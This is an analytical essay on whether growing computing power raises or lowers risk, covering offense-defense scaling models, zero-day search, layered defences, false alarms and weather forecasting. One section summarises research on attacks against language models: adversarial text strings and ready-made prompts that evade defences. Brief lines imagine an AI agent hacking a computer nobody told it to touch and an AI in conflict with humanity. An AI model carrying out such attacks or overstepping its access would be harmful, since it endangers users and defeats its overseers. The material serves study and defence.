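# Growing computing power as a source of risk and as a tool for predicting and detecting it

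## Why more computing power can both add to risk and help to detect it

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations that a person or organisation can carry out with the hardware and money it has. It has grown for decades, and people who study large-scale risks draw two conclusions from the growth. The first is that it makes the world more dangerous, because cheap calculation gives more people powerful tools and lets them build systems big and fast enough to fail badly. The second is that it makes danger easier to foresee, because more computing power also allows better forecasts, closer monitoring and quicker detection of threats. Both can be true, but their combined effect is an open question and probably differs a lot from one field to another.

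Much of the recent writing is about AI, so this section uses some AI terms. AI developers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to build an AI model, and it largely determines how capable the model is. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time someone runs it. The amount available determines how many copies can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. Inference compute matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large recent gains in mathematics, programming and science from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

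Harm is misuse if a person intended it and an accident otherwise. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line) might break into a computer that nobody told it to touch. This would be an accident if no person wanted it, even though it looks like an attack from the outside.

### The same calculations on both sides

Some programs feed millions of odd inputs to a piece of software to see what makes it crash. An attacker can run one to find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets them in, and the software's maker can run the same program to find what needs fixing.

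When computing gets cheaper, hobbyists can afford tools that once required a laboratory's budget, so more people can misuse or mishandle them. Those who already had the budget build larger and faster systems, which mainly adds to the risk of accidents, because software that acts a thousand times a second can repeat a mistake a thousand times before a person has read the first error message. Once a model exists, its owner can also run many copies, so a plan that used to need accomplices may now require only paying for more computing.

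Defenders use computing power for simulation, search and monitoring. With more of it, a weather model can divide the air into smaller boxes and represent storms that a coarser model misses. A search can cover more lines of code in the same time, and monitoring that used to rely on samples can run all day.

But monitoring also produces false alarms, which are harmless events that a detection system flags as harmful. Suppose a monitor checks a million harmless events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Somebody then has to review 1,000 false alarms a day. Using ten times the computing power to check ten times as many events at the same error rate would raise that to 10,000. The extra computing power helps only if it also lowers the error rate or is used to review some of the alarms.

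### Access and performance

Who gains when computing gets cheaper? Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, answer with a small model. Money buys operations, and operations yield performance:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $i$ is the amount a developer spends on training, $f_h$ converts dollars into operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into the performance $p$ of the finished model, assuming enough training data. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$, so the same spending buys more performance each year.

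Two effects follow. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance over time, for the leaders as well as everyone else. The paper illustrates the access effect with the cost of training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

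The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Cheaper hardware explains only a modest part of that growth. In the same data, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Most of the growth at the frontier therefore comes from higher spending, so hobbyists do not share in it.

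The price of using a given AI capability has also fallen quickly, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed level of benchmark performance. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a 40-fold fall a year for matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions, and 9-fold to 900-fold for other milestones.

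*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) traces such disagreements to the different ways price indices hold quality constant. Between January 2025 and July 2026, list prices fell by only about 7% a year in indices that follow the same model from month to month, while the average list price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about as much. All of the gain came from new models that did more for a similar price. Buyers of AI services have lately had something closer to the performance effect than to the same product at a falling price, although the comparison is loose because Pilz and colleagues model the cost of training.

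### Why large investors should meet dangers first

If a capability requires a level of model performance that nobody can yet reach, improvements in efficiency will bring it within reach of a large developer first, then a mid-sized company and eventually an individual, even if their training budgets stay the same. By the time the individual reaches that level, the large developer will be well past it. This order doesn't depend on whether the capability is useful or harmful, so Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to also be the first to reach most dangerous capabilities, such as automated hacking or help with designing a biological weapon.

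This gives defenders some time. The paper calls the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors a critical period. In that interval, the leading developer can test its model, warn governments, and use the model to defend against the weaker ones that others will have later, for instance by finding software flaws before those weaker models can exploit them. But if a model is dangerous because its makers cannot control it, the first accident would probably happen at a leading developer, because leading developers reach new capabilities first.

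The length of the critical period matters most here, and the paper does not estimate it. Its curves are conceptual, with no claim about their slopes. The basic model also assumes that actors can use only the models they train themselves, which is false. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives others its capabilities immediately and permanently, and a thief who steals the parameters gains the same capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe a third route, distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until the public is already using it, leaving no critical period to use. However, large developers increase their budgets faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries to themselves,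 both of which lengthen their lead.

Large investors in computing power will not always be the first to see a danger, because some specialised tools need far less compute to train. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about $10^{20}$ FLOP of training compute, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. A specialised tool trained with that little compute could turn out to be dangerous.

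Performance can also hit a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then the best programs have had almost no room to improve while others catch up. Near a ceiling, a rich defender can still run more copies of its models than its opponents can, but its models are no longer much better than theirs.

Whether a lead helps the defender depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard an attack is compared with defending against it, for a given kind of attack and given resources. Where the balance strongly favours the attacker, even a clear lead may not help. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a very capable protein predictor might still not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

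### Early statements

The argument is older than the current AI boom. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) called technology's potential to help solve global challenges "almost limitless" and its potential to accelerate existing risks and create new ones just as large. They were writing about technology in general, but in a separate passage they said that processing power, together with sensors, smartphones and networks, makes new kinds of early-warning system possible. They wanted such systems to monitor decisions, investments and changes in the law as well as the physical world. In its risk report of the same year, the World Economic Forum warned that exponential growth in computing power could bring "a tipping point that could significantly amplify risks", as quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging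 Technologies in *World Economic Forum highlights risks of emerging technologies*.

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, tried to turn that half into arithmetic. Suppose $n$ groups have a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and each has the same small probability $p$ of causing one in a given year. One group gets through one year safely with probability $1 - p$. All $n$ groups get through $T$ years with probability $(1 - p)^{nT}$, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

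$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{nT}$$

If 100 groups each pose a yearly risk of 0.00001, the total risk reaches about 10% over a century. But the number of groups, $n$, grows as the technology gets cheaper. The draft estimates that halving a price roughly triples the number of people who can afford it, given the current distribution of wealth in America.

With the same starting numbers, if the number of groups doubles every two years, the risk reaches 10% in about 11 years instead of a century. Making every group ten times more careful would delay that point by only about seven years.

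This model is not a reliable source of dates, because the text is an unfinished draft that still contains its authors' queries about the equations, and it treats all groups as equally dangerous and independent of each other. A group that can afford a technology is also still far from being able to cause a catastrophe with it. More importantly, the formula leaves out defenders who might notice preparations or interrupt an attempt, so growth in computing increases the number of groups but doesn't help anyone monitor them. Yet one of the remedies Shovelain and Turchin suggest is a global control system that might rely on AI-based monitoring, which would use computing power to detect risk.

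### Predicting, detecting, stopping and recovering

Dealing with a harm involves at least four different tasks. Predicting it means estimating its chance before it begins. Detecting it means noticing that it, or the preparation for it, is under way. Stopping it means keeping it from happening or spreading, and recovering means restoring what it damaged. People who expect computing power to make the world safer often go from saying that a harm could be predicted to saying that it could be prevented, without acknowledging the difference.

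Hospital staff might know that their old software makes a break-in likely this year without knowing that an intruder logged in last night. If a monitor flags the login, someone still needs the authority to disconnect a machine that patients depend on. If nobody disconnects it in time, the hospital needs copies of its records that the intruder could not reach.

Computing power helps most with predicting and detecting harm. Stopping it tends to depend on permission and people as well. Pilz and colleagues point out that an automated cyber defence might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a human decision, which brings its own risks. They also warn that protecting people from manipulation by AI may mean monitoring private messages, so detection can also face limits that more hardware would not remove.

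Recovery often needs little computing. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures by whether they help a society to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Their examples for recovery include offline backups and stockpiles of vaccines. They note that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. They find little concrete evidence of how well any of these measures would work against harms from AI.

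A claim that computing power has made some danger better or worse therefore needs a particular case behind it, and four questions about that case:

1. What did computing power add to the risk? A storm gains nothing from faster computers, while an intruder may gain a great deal.
2. What did it add to prediction or detection?
3. What limited the defence? It may have been computing power, but it may equally have been data, false alarms, staff, legal authority or the time it takes to install a fix.
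4. Which side gained more, counting the harm that people actually prevented and not only the warnings they received?

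## What models predict when attackers and defenders both gain computing power

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when an attacker and a defender both double their computing power, the two increases often don't cancel out. Suppose a country can afford to fortify only half of its border. An invader can go through the other half, so the wall does little good. If both countries then double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader's larger army has no gap to use. Cost seems to have been one reason France never extended the Maginot Line, its chain of eastern fortifications, along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore suggest that doubling both sides' resources in 1940 would plausibly have helped France.

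### Searching for a limited number of flaws

The same paper applies this reasoning to zero-days, which are software vulnerabilities unknown to the maker, so no fix exists. Both sides search the same software. The defender fixes any flaw it finds, but if only the attacker finds a flaw, the attacker has a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe count better search tools as an increase in effort on both sides, so the model covers growth in computing power as well as in budgets.

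Let $N$ be the number of flaws, and let $A$ and $D$ be the attacker's and defender's efforts, measured in units that each find one flaw on average. The model assumes that the two searches are unrelated, that no new flaws appear while they run, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left.

The attacker then finds $\min(N, A)$ flaws, because there are only $N$ to find. The defender finds $\min(N, D)$ and misses the rest, which is a share $(N - \min(N, D))/N$ of the total. Since the searches are unrelated, the defender also misses that share of the flaws the attacker has found. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero-days:

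$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

If there are 100 flaws and the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them, then at an effort of 10 the attacker finds 10 flaws. The defender has missed 90% of those, so 9 are left to exploit. That number rises to 25 at an effort of 50, then falls to 9 at 90 and zero at 100. Growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

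While effort is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so almost everything the attacker finds is usable. Overlap becomes common only once each side can find a large part of the total. The defender's coverage also matters more than the ratio between the two sides' efforts. An attacker with twice the defender's effort gets 50 zero-days when the defender's effort is 50. When the defender's effort is 100, the attacker gets none with any amount of effort.

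### When to expect this pattern

Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it can also arise without all of them:

- Local defence superiority: an attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing. A fixed flaw, for example, is useless to the attacker.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, there is probably at least one point where the attacker has much better coverage than the defender.
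- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably lacks saturation. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. If ten missiles come, about five get through, and if a hundred come, about fifty do. The ship can't build a solid wall of interceptors, because they would interfere with each other, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, but they are not confident.

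Saturation is also the condition I'd-like-to-have for software, and it depends on how much the two searches overlap.

 

If both sides run similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, both find flaws in the same order, and a defender who matches the attacker's effort, however large, leaves nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human testers do, and that this could offset the attacker's early gain. But the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, in which case more searching on both sides would strongly favour the attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching does favour the attacker when effort is low. For software with a very large number of flaws, every budget so far could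 count as low.

### When new flaws keep appearing

Programmers constantly add new code, which brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find most of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones appear. AI may make new flaws appear faster. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the security researcher Andrew Lohn's expectation that AI will lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend", although it may also help people design safer ones.

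*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws as a queue, which grows as flaws arrive and shrinks as defenders deal with them. In this model, if AI makes arrivals, attacks and defence all four times faster, the number of open flaws settles at the same level as before, because the rates stay in proportion. If only the attackers have AI, the number rises substantially. Even when everything speeds up equally, four times as many flaws pass through the queue each year, so if the same fraction of them leads to a break-in, there are four times as many break-ins.

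Attackers also copy each other in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), where a flaw already under attack draws in more attackers until it is fixed. The expected number of exploits then stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the repair of flaws. A defender who is excellent at finding flaws but slow to fix them does not meet this condition.

An attacker may also decide that searching isn't worth the money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) has the defender invest first and the attacker respond. The attacker gives up once

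$$m\mu \geq \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

where $m$ is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws, $\mu$ is the rate at which it repairs them, $v$ is the value of a compromise to the attacker, $r$ is how productive the attacker's search is, and $c_A$ is what that search costs. Now suppose that more computing power doubles $m$ and $r$ and changes nothing else. Both sides of the inequality double, so an attacker who found it worthwhile to search before still does. To deter that attacker, the defender has to speed up repair as well, or improve its search by more than the attacker does.

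### When defenders fix only some of what they find

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's original model, attackers can no longer use a flaw once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Until a user does, attackers can still use the flaw against that user, even though it is public. Security staff call a flaw in this state an n-day.

The following extension is made here and does not come from their paper. Suppose the defender fixes only a share $p$ of the flaws it finds in time to stop an attack. With equal effort $x$ on both sides, up to $N$, the defender finds a given flaw with probability $x/N$ and closes it in time with probability $px/N$. The attacker, who finds $x$ flaws, keeps

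$$x\left(1 - \frac{px}{N}\right)$$

With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Effort on each side | All fixed in time ($p = 1$) | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 |

The attacker's total peaks at an effort of $N/(2p)$. If $p$ is one half or less, the flaws run out before either side reaches that peak, so more search power helps the attacker throughout, and there is no later phase in which it helps the defender.

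Fixing also matters more as search improves. Raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.8 saves the defender half a flaw at an effort of 10 and 50 flaws at an effort of 100. The extension simplifies by treating $p$ as constant. Computing power can raise $p$ by helping to write and test fixes, but it can also lower $p$ by uncovering many new flaws if the same few people have to deal with them all.

### Encryption

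In encryption, growth in computing power has mostly helped the defender. An attacker who tries every possible key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ keys to try, so one more bit doubles the search and adds almost no work for the user.

DES, for many years the American government's standard cipher, has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. That was too few by 1998, when a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. A 128-bit key has $2^{72}$ times as many possibilities, and a machine a billion times faster than the one from 1998 would need tens of billions of years to search them. But a large quantum computer would break the public-key ciphers behind most secure web connections, because a known quantum algorithm solves the underlying mathematical problems without trying every key.

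Attackers rarely try every key. Instead, they steal a password or exploit a flaw in the software that handles the key, in which case the models of flaw-finding apply again.

### Many attackers and several layers of defence

Cheaper computing also lets attackers make more attempts, and Shovelain and Turchin's formula for catastrophes applies to these attempts too. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1 - q)^n$. For $q = 0.001$, that chance is 9.5% with 100 attempts and 63% with 1,000.

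The formula depends heavily on attack attempts being independent. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and networks of hijacked computers repeat the same technique, so a defence that stops one attempt typically stops them all. AI agents that each invent their own approach would make real attacks fit the formula more closely.

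Lohn proposes adding layers of defence. If an attacker has to get past $k$ independent defences, and each fails with probability $f$, then $q = f^k$. Three defences that each fail one time in ten give the 0.001 above. A fourth lowers it to 0.0001, which offsets a tenfold increase in attacks and cuts the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds from 63% to 9.5%. In practice, layers slow down and annoy users, and they may share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens all of them.

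Attackers who learn are harder to stop, because they can break the layers of defence one at a time and keep their progress. The defender has to catch them while they are trying. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. The chance that anyone gets through unnoticed is less than 5%. But this result is very sensitive to the detection rate. If the rate falls to 2.5%, then by the same formula an undetected breach is practically certain.

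### False alarms

Detection is difficult when harmful events are rare. Suppose a monitor watches a billion events, of which 100 are harmful, and it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 95 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 10,000 would be real, and there would be too many for any security team to review.

Defenders can use extra computing power to run a second check on everything the monitor flags. If that check is as good as the first and its errors are independent, about a thousand false alarms and 90 real ones remain, which a team could work through. But the system then misses about 10 harmful events instead of 5.

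If the errors are not independent, much of this gain disappears. Running the same program again on the same data would leave all million false alarms. Even if only a tenth of them come from events that both checks always wrongly flag, about 101,000 remain. An attacker can also design an intrusion to get past both checks. The extra computing power is therefore probably better used on a check that uses different data, such as whether the person logging in is in the building, than on a second check by a similar model.

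Lohn also argues that if AI reduces the work of inspecting false alarms, defenders can set their monitors to flag more activity and so miss fewer attacks.

### Measured costs of attack and defence in language models

All of these models leave open how much attack a given amount of defence offsets. This is convenient to measure in AI language models, because researchers can count the computing operations each side uses. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first posted in 2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The main attack adds a short string of text to the input and keeps adjusting it until the model gives the wrong answer, so an attacker with more computing power can find a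 more effective string.

The defence was adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, trains it on the attacked examples, and repeats. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Increasing model size without this training was a much less reliable defence. Larger models in one family resisted attacks better on film reviews, but on spam a more than fiftyfold increase in size made the attack succeed more often.

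Howe and colleagues then compared the computing power used for attack and defense on the spam task. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. So if both sides double their computing power, the attacker gains. But the defender started from a better position with larger models, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computing power than defending it. This resembles offensive-then-defensive scaling, although nobody has observed the later, defensive phase. Adversarial training also failed to reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the string at the start of the input instead of the end.

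Later work gives some support to the hopeful half of this result. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the computing power a defender needs to cut the attack success rate to 10%. The amount grew with model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. As a share of the computing power used for initial training, it fell from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. However, the attacker had a fixed number of steps, so the test didn't measure what happens when attackers scale up too. Models that trained only against a weaker attack never reached the 10% target.

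*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they use, is less encouraging. It finds that larger models strongly deter attacks that need a lot of computing power but offer little protection against ready-made prompts, which need very little. Attackers can also develop a compute-heavy attack on a small model and then use it on a large one. An attacker will presumably pick the least demanding method that works, so I would put more weight on these weaknesses than on the computing power needed for the strongest attack.

 

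Defenders can also use computing power to let the model reason for longer before it answers. In tests on models that read both images and text, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this helps most when the model is already robust. A developer who has skipped adversarial training therefore can't expect longer reasoning to make up for it.

### Does the balance change in practice?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that growing computing power greatly shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.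 Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on people who expect AI to be different.

His tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. Hackers have to protect their own secrets and invaders have to hold what they conquer, so a technology that makes attack or defence easier may not give either side an advantage. A later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that spending adjusts. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carrier.

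Garfinkel and Dafoe's model allows for another explanation of the decades of apparent stability. If software grows as fast as the power to search it, the two sides stay at the same point on the curve. An effort of 10 on 100 flaws gives the attacker 9% of them, and so does an effort of 100 on 1,000 flaws. Past stability would then be weak evidence of what happens when search power grows much faster than the amount of code.

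Several respondents question whether Tabarrok's figures measure the balance. Ben Stewart, commenting on the essay, points out that war deaths depend on many other things, and that cannons did make castles obsolete. In his reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe notes that a strong defence can make wars longer and therefore deadlier, as in the First World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) uses the same war as an example of failed forecasting, because most analysts did not notice beforehand that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance heavily towards defence.

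The figures for cyberattacks are also hard to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. The report also describes how attackers can adopt whatever AI tools work, while defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and have no standard way to check the quality of AI products.

Tabarrok's explanation also fails for some attackers. Wei Dai, another commenter, points out that a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend. The commenter gwern adds that we can't use history to rule out weapons that were feasible but that no government had a use for, such as nuclear bombs designed to poison whole regions.

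*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* objects to the question because there is a separate balance for every pair of opponents and every objective. In its example, a country builds walls against one neighbour. The walls would also contain an epidemic, so a second neighbour can now use biological weapons against the country with less fear of infecting itself. On this view, a claim about whether the balance has changed means little unless it specifies the attack.

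Even a stable long-run balance between attackers and defenders may not protect a defender who can't survive a temporary disadvantage. O'Keefe, writing about a possible conflict between humanity and an AI system, points out that states have permanently destroyed others with an advantage that may have been only temporary. Speed could create such an advantage. The commenter finm suggests that if defence includes a fixed delay, such as the time people need to respond, making everything else faster favours the attacker. For example, a two-week delay in installing a fix does far more harm when attackers need a day to exploit a flaw than when they need months.

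## Weather forecasting, a case without an opponent

Weather forecasting shows what computing power can do for prediction when no attacker also benefits from it. Storms don't change course in response to forecasts, and faster computers don't make them stronger, apart from a small effect through the electricity they use. The results are also unusually easy to check, because forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather that followed.

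### How a numerical forecast works

A numerical forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A computer divides the air into a grid of boxes and stores the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in each one. It then uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the day being forecast.

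In 2015, the main model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divided the atmosphere into two million columns of boxes, spaced 16 km apart. It advanced ten minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, 2015). The model represented anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, with formulas that approximate its average effect.

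A finer grid needs fewer of these approximations but more computing power. Halving the spacing doubles the number of boxes in each horizontal direction. The time step usually has to halve too, because the calculation becomes unstable if air can cross more than about one box in a step. Each halving therefore takes 2 × 2 × 2, or eight, times the computing power. Going from 16 km to 1 km takes four halvings, which requires about 4,000 times the computing power, even without adding vertical layers.

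Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Computing power grew about a hundredfold per decade over the same period. But Bauer and colleagues don't assign a share of the improvement to computing power, because the causes depend on each other. A more accurate model agrees better with observations, so forecasters can use more of them, which improves the next forecast.

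Forecasts for the southern hemisphere used to be clearly worse than those for the northern hemisphere, which has far more weather stations. The gap closed after 1999, once forecasters had learned to make good use of satellite data. Their new method adjusts the model's starting state until a short forecast matches the observations from the past several hours. The method took more than ten years to develop and runs the model over the same hours repeatedly, so closing the gap required satellites, mathematics and fast computers together.

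Computing power doesn't make up for missing observations. Bauer and colleagues describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. Its errors seemed to come from the tropical East Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When researchers reran the forecast while holding that one region close to its true state, about half of the error over Europe disappeared.

### Why each extra day costs more

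Small errors in the starting state grow as the forecast runs. Suppose they double every two days and a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches $E$. If the starting error is $e_0$, the forecast is useful for

$$t = 2\log_2\frac{E}{e_0} \text{ days}$$

Making the starting error ten times smaller adds $2\log_2 10$, or about 6.6, days to the forecast range. Adding another 6.6 days means cutting the error tenfold again, to a hundredth of its original size. If nothing else improved, the historical gain of one day per decade would correspond to cutting the starting error by about 29% each decade.

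Under this formula, a good enough starting state could extend a forecast by any number of days. The limit arises because errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. An error about one thundercloud may double within hours and then spread to the weather around it. Measuring ever smaller features therefore adds less and less time to the forecast. If the first improvement added four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, the total would never exceed eight days.

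The meteorologist Edward Lorenz worked out the general idea and founded chaos theory in the process. Bauer and colleagues put the limit of prediction at one to two weeks for high-impact weather and hours to days for small-scale events. Large-scale patterns are predictable for about a month, and some features of the global circulation for about a season. A seasonal forecast can therefore show that a month will probably be wet, but not which days it will rain.

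Forecasting centres also use computing power to run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 30 of 50 runs produce rain, the chance of rain is roughly 60%. Ensembles do little to extend how far ahead the weather can be predicted, but they help people judge how much to trust a forecast.

### Models that learn from past weather

Since 2025, ECMWF has also run an AI model called AIFS. It learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. Its developers first train it to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead, usually on data from 1979 onward. They then train it on its own predictions, up to 72 hours ahead, so that it learns to handle its own errors, as *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes.

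Training a machine-learned weather model takes a lot of computing but is done once, and running the trained model takes little. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's AI chips. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that AIFS, ECMWF's machine-learned model, produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system. ECMWF made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025 alongside its physics-based model, and AIFS forecasts come out earlier than that model's, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

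A weather service without a supercomputer can now run a good global AI model if someone else has trained it, an access effect that helps defenders. But most AI models take their starting state from the large physics-based centres and learned from data those centres produced, so the older systems are still needed.

Hurricanes are a hard test of forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has cut the errors in its track forecasts for one to three days ahead by about 75% over the past couple of decades, according to its own *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In the 2025 Atlantic season, the NHC's average error was 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. Google DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. In a preliminary comparison reported in *Google's AI weather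 model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025), the DeepMind model's average error at five days was 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the main American physics-based model.

DeepMind's hurricane model increased its lead in 2026. By 6 September, its five-day track forecasts in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). An August paper in *Nature*, described in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), found that DeepMind's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A one-day gain used to take about a decade of work, although that figure is for general weather patterns, not hurricanes.

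The most accurate model may not be the most useful one for ordering an evacuation. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error, but its predictions jumped around between runs. The official forecast from the National Hurricane Center (NHC) shifted gradually. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compared the two, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that the NHC deliberately trades some accuracy for consistency because officials can't reverse an evacuation every six hours.

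A model can also predict a storm's path well but its strength poorly. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model beat the centre's physics-based model on hurricane tracks in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that professional forecasters prefer.

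### Record-breaking heat

An AI model learns from past weather, so it might do badly on weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that, compared with physics-based models, AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken and by how much. The underestimates were largest for heat records.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute the comparison. Many AI models learn by minimising the average squared error, which rewards them for predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, a forecast of 39 °C minimises that error. A single run of a physics-based model would give something like 36 or 42 °C, and would sometimes predict the record. The averaged forecast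 then looks worse on record days even if it contains as much information.

They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, over all land areas in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a routine statistical correction, since weather services seldom publish raw output.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Records observed per record forecast (72 hours ahead) | Improvement in forecasting whether a record would fall (72 hours ahead) |
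|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | baseline |
| ECMWF physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |

About four in ten heat records were hotter than every run in the raw physics-based ensemble. One was in London on 19 July 2022, when every run from three and a half days earlier was too cool. The statistical correction fixed most of these misses, but it did so by predicting too many records, while the AI ensembles predicted about the right number.

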